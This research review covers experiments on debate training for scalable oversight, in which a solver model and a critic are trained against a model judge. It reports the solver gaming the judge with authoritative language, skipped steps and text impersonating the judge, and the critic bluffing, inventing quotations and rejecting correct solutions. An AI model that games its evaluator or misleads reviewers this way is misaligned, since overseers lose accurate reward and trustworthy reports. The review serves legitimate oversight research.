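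The warning sign in such runs is a reward that rises while accuracy and the judge's MCC (the correlation between verdicts and the truth) stay flat or fall. Accuracy and MCC both require gold labels, so a developer has to keep a labelled sample out of training to detect this.

### Training a solver and its critic together

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this decline in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. Their *solver*, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answer was right and was not itself trained. In the debate version, a *critic* read the solution and wrote one critique before the judge decided. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it,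 the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

One model learned both the solver and critic roles. After training, the developers keep only its first answer as the solver, so the critic serves only to improve the reward signal.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers. The gain at the peak was only two percentage points, and the results after it matter more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near the peak is safer than one where training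 has to be stopped at the right moment.

Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions also included text written as if it came from the judge or the critic. The judge had not changed, but its written assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, a drop that a developer could track without gold labels.

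With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the other habits to the same extent. The critic correctly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded.

The comparison favours debate because the solver learned more slowly in debate training. To keep that training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained the solver. The solver might therefore have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses even if the critic had contributed nothing. A run without a critic, at the same lower rate and for more steps, would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

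The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure overstates the certainty because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different settings, and had only one run with correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The judge's MCC held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critic. Both debates with the weakened judge had two players, so slow learning is a less likely explanation for the difference between them. The extra round produced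 better solutions even though the critic often bluffed or made up quotations and the solver responded with accusations, which was not how the designers had hoped they would argue.

In a further test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. The reward overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead during training might not lose the tendency so easily.

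Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, much as raters do in RLHF, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop the later decline.

### Why critiques had a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the work that the solver's accuracy collapsed. A solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, and that difference disappears when the judge rejects nearly everything. The critic also has the advantage of writing second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution.

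Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced by a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The solver's accuracy remained stable under all three limits. At the 150-word limit, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debate. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

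A 150-word critique may be too short to explain a subtle error to a judge who can't solve the problem, so the judge may accept the wrong solution. If this happens often, training could favour errors that take a long time to explain, which would bring back some of the difficulty of obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking for better rules or stronger judges that would make longer critiques safe.

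Debates with human judges have had similar length limits, roughly 130 words a turn in Michael and colleagues' experiment and 150 in Khan and colleagues'. So those experiments can't show whether people would resist the long critiques that overwhelmed the model judge.

### When the critic learns to mislead

At about the same time, Wells and others trained debaters on mathematics problems and got a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

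The solver can keep improving even as the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The critic then becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 76% to 43%, but a right solution is still 25 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for being right. If the judge accepted only 2% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, the solver would have almost no signal to learn from.

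A developer who watches only for a rising reward would miss this failure, because the solver's reward falls. It is better to track the false positive rate and the hit rate separately. A rising false positive rate means the solver is persuading the judge to accept more wrong answers, and a falling hit rate means the critic is persuading the judge to reject correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the results mainly to the tasks and models. They say the starting model in the other experiment had nearly mastered the problems as both solver and critic, which they think led that team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they updated all of the model's parameters instead of a subset.

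Problem difficulty probably matters, because a critic who faces mostly correct solutions can seldom win honestly. But Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and their critic also overwhelmed the judge until they limited its words. The word limit may therefore explain as much of the difference as the models do. Both experiments also rewarded the critic for every rejection, even when the solution was correct.

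Rewarding the critic for being right would remove that incentive, but it requires gold labels and may not be enough. When Kenton and colleagues held the solver fixed and rewarded the critic for judging solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

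In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in another protocol, prover-estimator debate, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on long reading tasks.

### Whether the critic needs training

If rewarding the critic teaches it to bluff, a developer might prefer to train only the solver. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, investigated this with *best-of-n* selection, a cheap imitation of training in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the judge likes best. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every pair. If the $N$ solutions are ranked from least to most convincing, best-of-$n$ selection picks the one at rank $k$ with probability

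$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, it picks the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice.

On programming problems, solutions selected by the judge's score alone were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique that wasn't selected for persuasiveness prevented this loss of accuracy. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and on visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks, though the method was too noisy to rule out a small one.

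Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a solver trained against a fixed critic did no better than one without a critic, and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train both. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition may not have been met in both experiments.

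The amount of optimisation could also explain the disagreement. Ten samples have about a 1% chance of including a trick that appears in one answer in 1,000, but training can teach a model to use that trick routinely. Best-of-n selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one problem and using it on the next.

Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained the model on correct answers, it earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when a judge supplied the reward, and the difference between the two gaps grew when they used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough against ten samples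 but fail against a solver that has practised on thousands of problems. To test this, researchers could train solvers against fixed and trained critics, using the same learning rate and number of updates.

### Model judges as stand-ins for people

The judges in all of these training experiments were models. Kenton and colleagues expect models to judge in practice too, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than people could read quickly enough. They would have people design the debate's rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. But auditors who share the model judge's weaknesses may miss the same errors.

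*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an earlier paper, came closer to human judgment because its judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. It used hidden-story debates like those of Michael and colleagues. Training raised the debaters' estimated win rate against an average version of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge also won more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

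The self-play study then tested whether the debaters had learned something that worked only on that judge. It scored successive versions of the models with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been trained on human verdicts. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The debaters had also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less. This suggests that facing an opponent discourages models from learning tricks that work on only one judge. But both judges came from the same company and may share weaknesses that people lack. The first judge had also been trained on debates between people and untrained models, so it may not react as a person would to arguments from models trained to win.

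| Weakness | Evidence from models | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The critic won with long critiques until researchers limited them | Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect in the detective debates, but it was not significant on its own |
| Authoritative tone | The solver used it more as its reward rose | Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in authoritative answers |
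| Text posing as the judge or critic | Nearly all of the solver's late solutions contained it | Untested, but a form that labels each speaker should make it easy to spot |
| Order of arguments | Some small models depend heavily on it | Unclear, because the detective debates mixed order with differences between stories |

Length and tone are the weaknesses that model and human judges are most likely to share. Liu and colleagues provide indirect support. They screened slanted speeches on model judges, and the speeches that swayed a model also swayed people. But they did not show people any speeches that had swayed no model, so we can't tell whether a model's reaction predicts a person's.

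People and models can also react to the same set of debates in opposite ways. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates made people more accurate but lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Gemma started with far more right answers than the people, so it had fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. Testing a protocol with a model judge could therefore underestimate how well it works for people, as well as overestimate it. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether people and models make the same mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the debates that lead people to wrong answers also mislead models.

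### Putting people in the loop

In a first study, researchers could train a solver against a model judge and have people assess solutions from saved versions of the solver. Suppose they save five versions from a run with a critic and five from a run without one. If they collect 110 verdicts on right solutions and 110 on wrong ones for each version, they need 2,200 verdicts in total. At five minutes each and $18 an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues paid, that would cost about $3,300. If people's false positive rate rises along with the model judge's, the solver has learned to mislead people as well as the model judge.

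This design can't reveal tricks that work only on people, because the solver never learns from human verdicts. To find those tricks, researchers would have to train the solver directly on human verdicts. Wang's runs used 64 answers a step, so 150 steps would need 9,600 verdicts, which would cost about $14,400 in judges' time at the same rate. Collecting eight verdicts per answer, as Kenton and colleagues did, would raise the cost to about $115,000. Researchers could spend less by training a model judge on human verdicts and updating it regularly with verdicts on the newest debates.

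The problems should be ones people can't solve unaided but whose answers they can check with help, and only the researchers should see the gold labels. One group of people should supply the verdicts used in training and a different group should test the final model, because the first group may learn to recognise the model's habits. The final test should also repeat some debates without a critic, to show whether the solver's own answers have become more misleading.

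Varying the word limit would also be useful. If people can read 500-word critiques without rejecting more correct answers, the 150-word limit may be necessary only for model judges. If they can't, designers who want longer critiques will need another way to stop the critic from winning by writing more.
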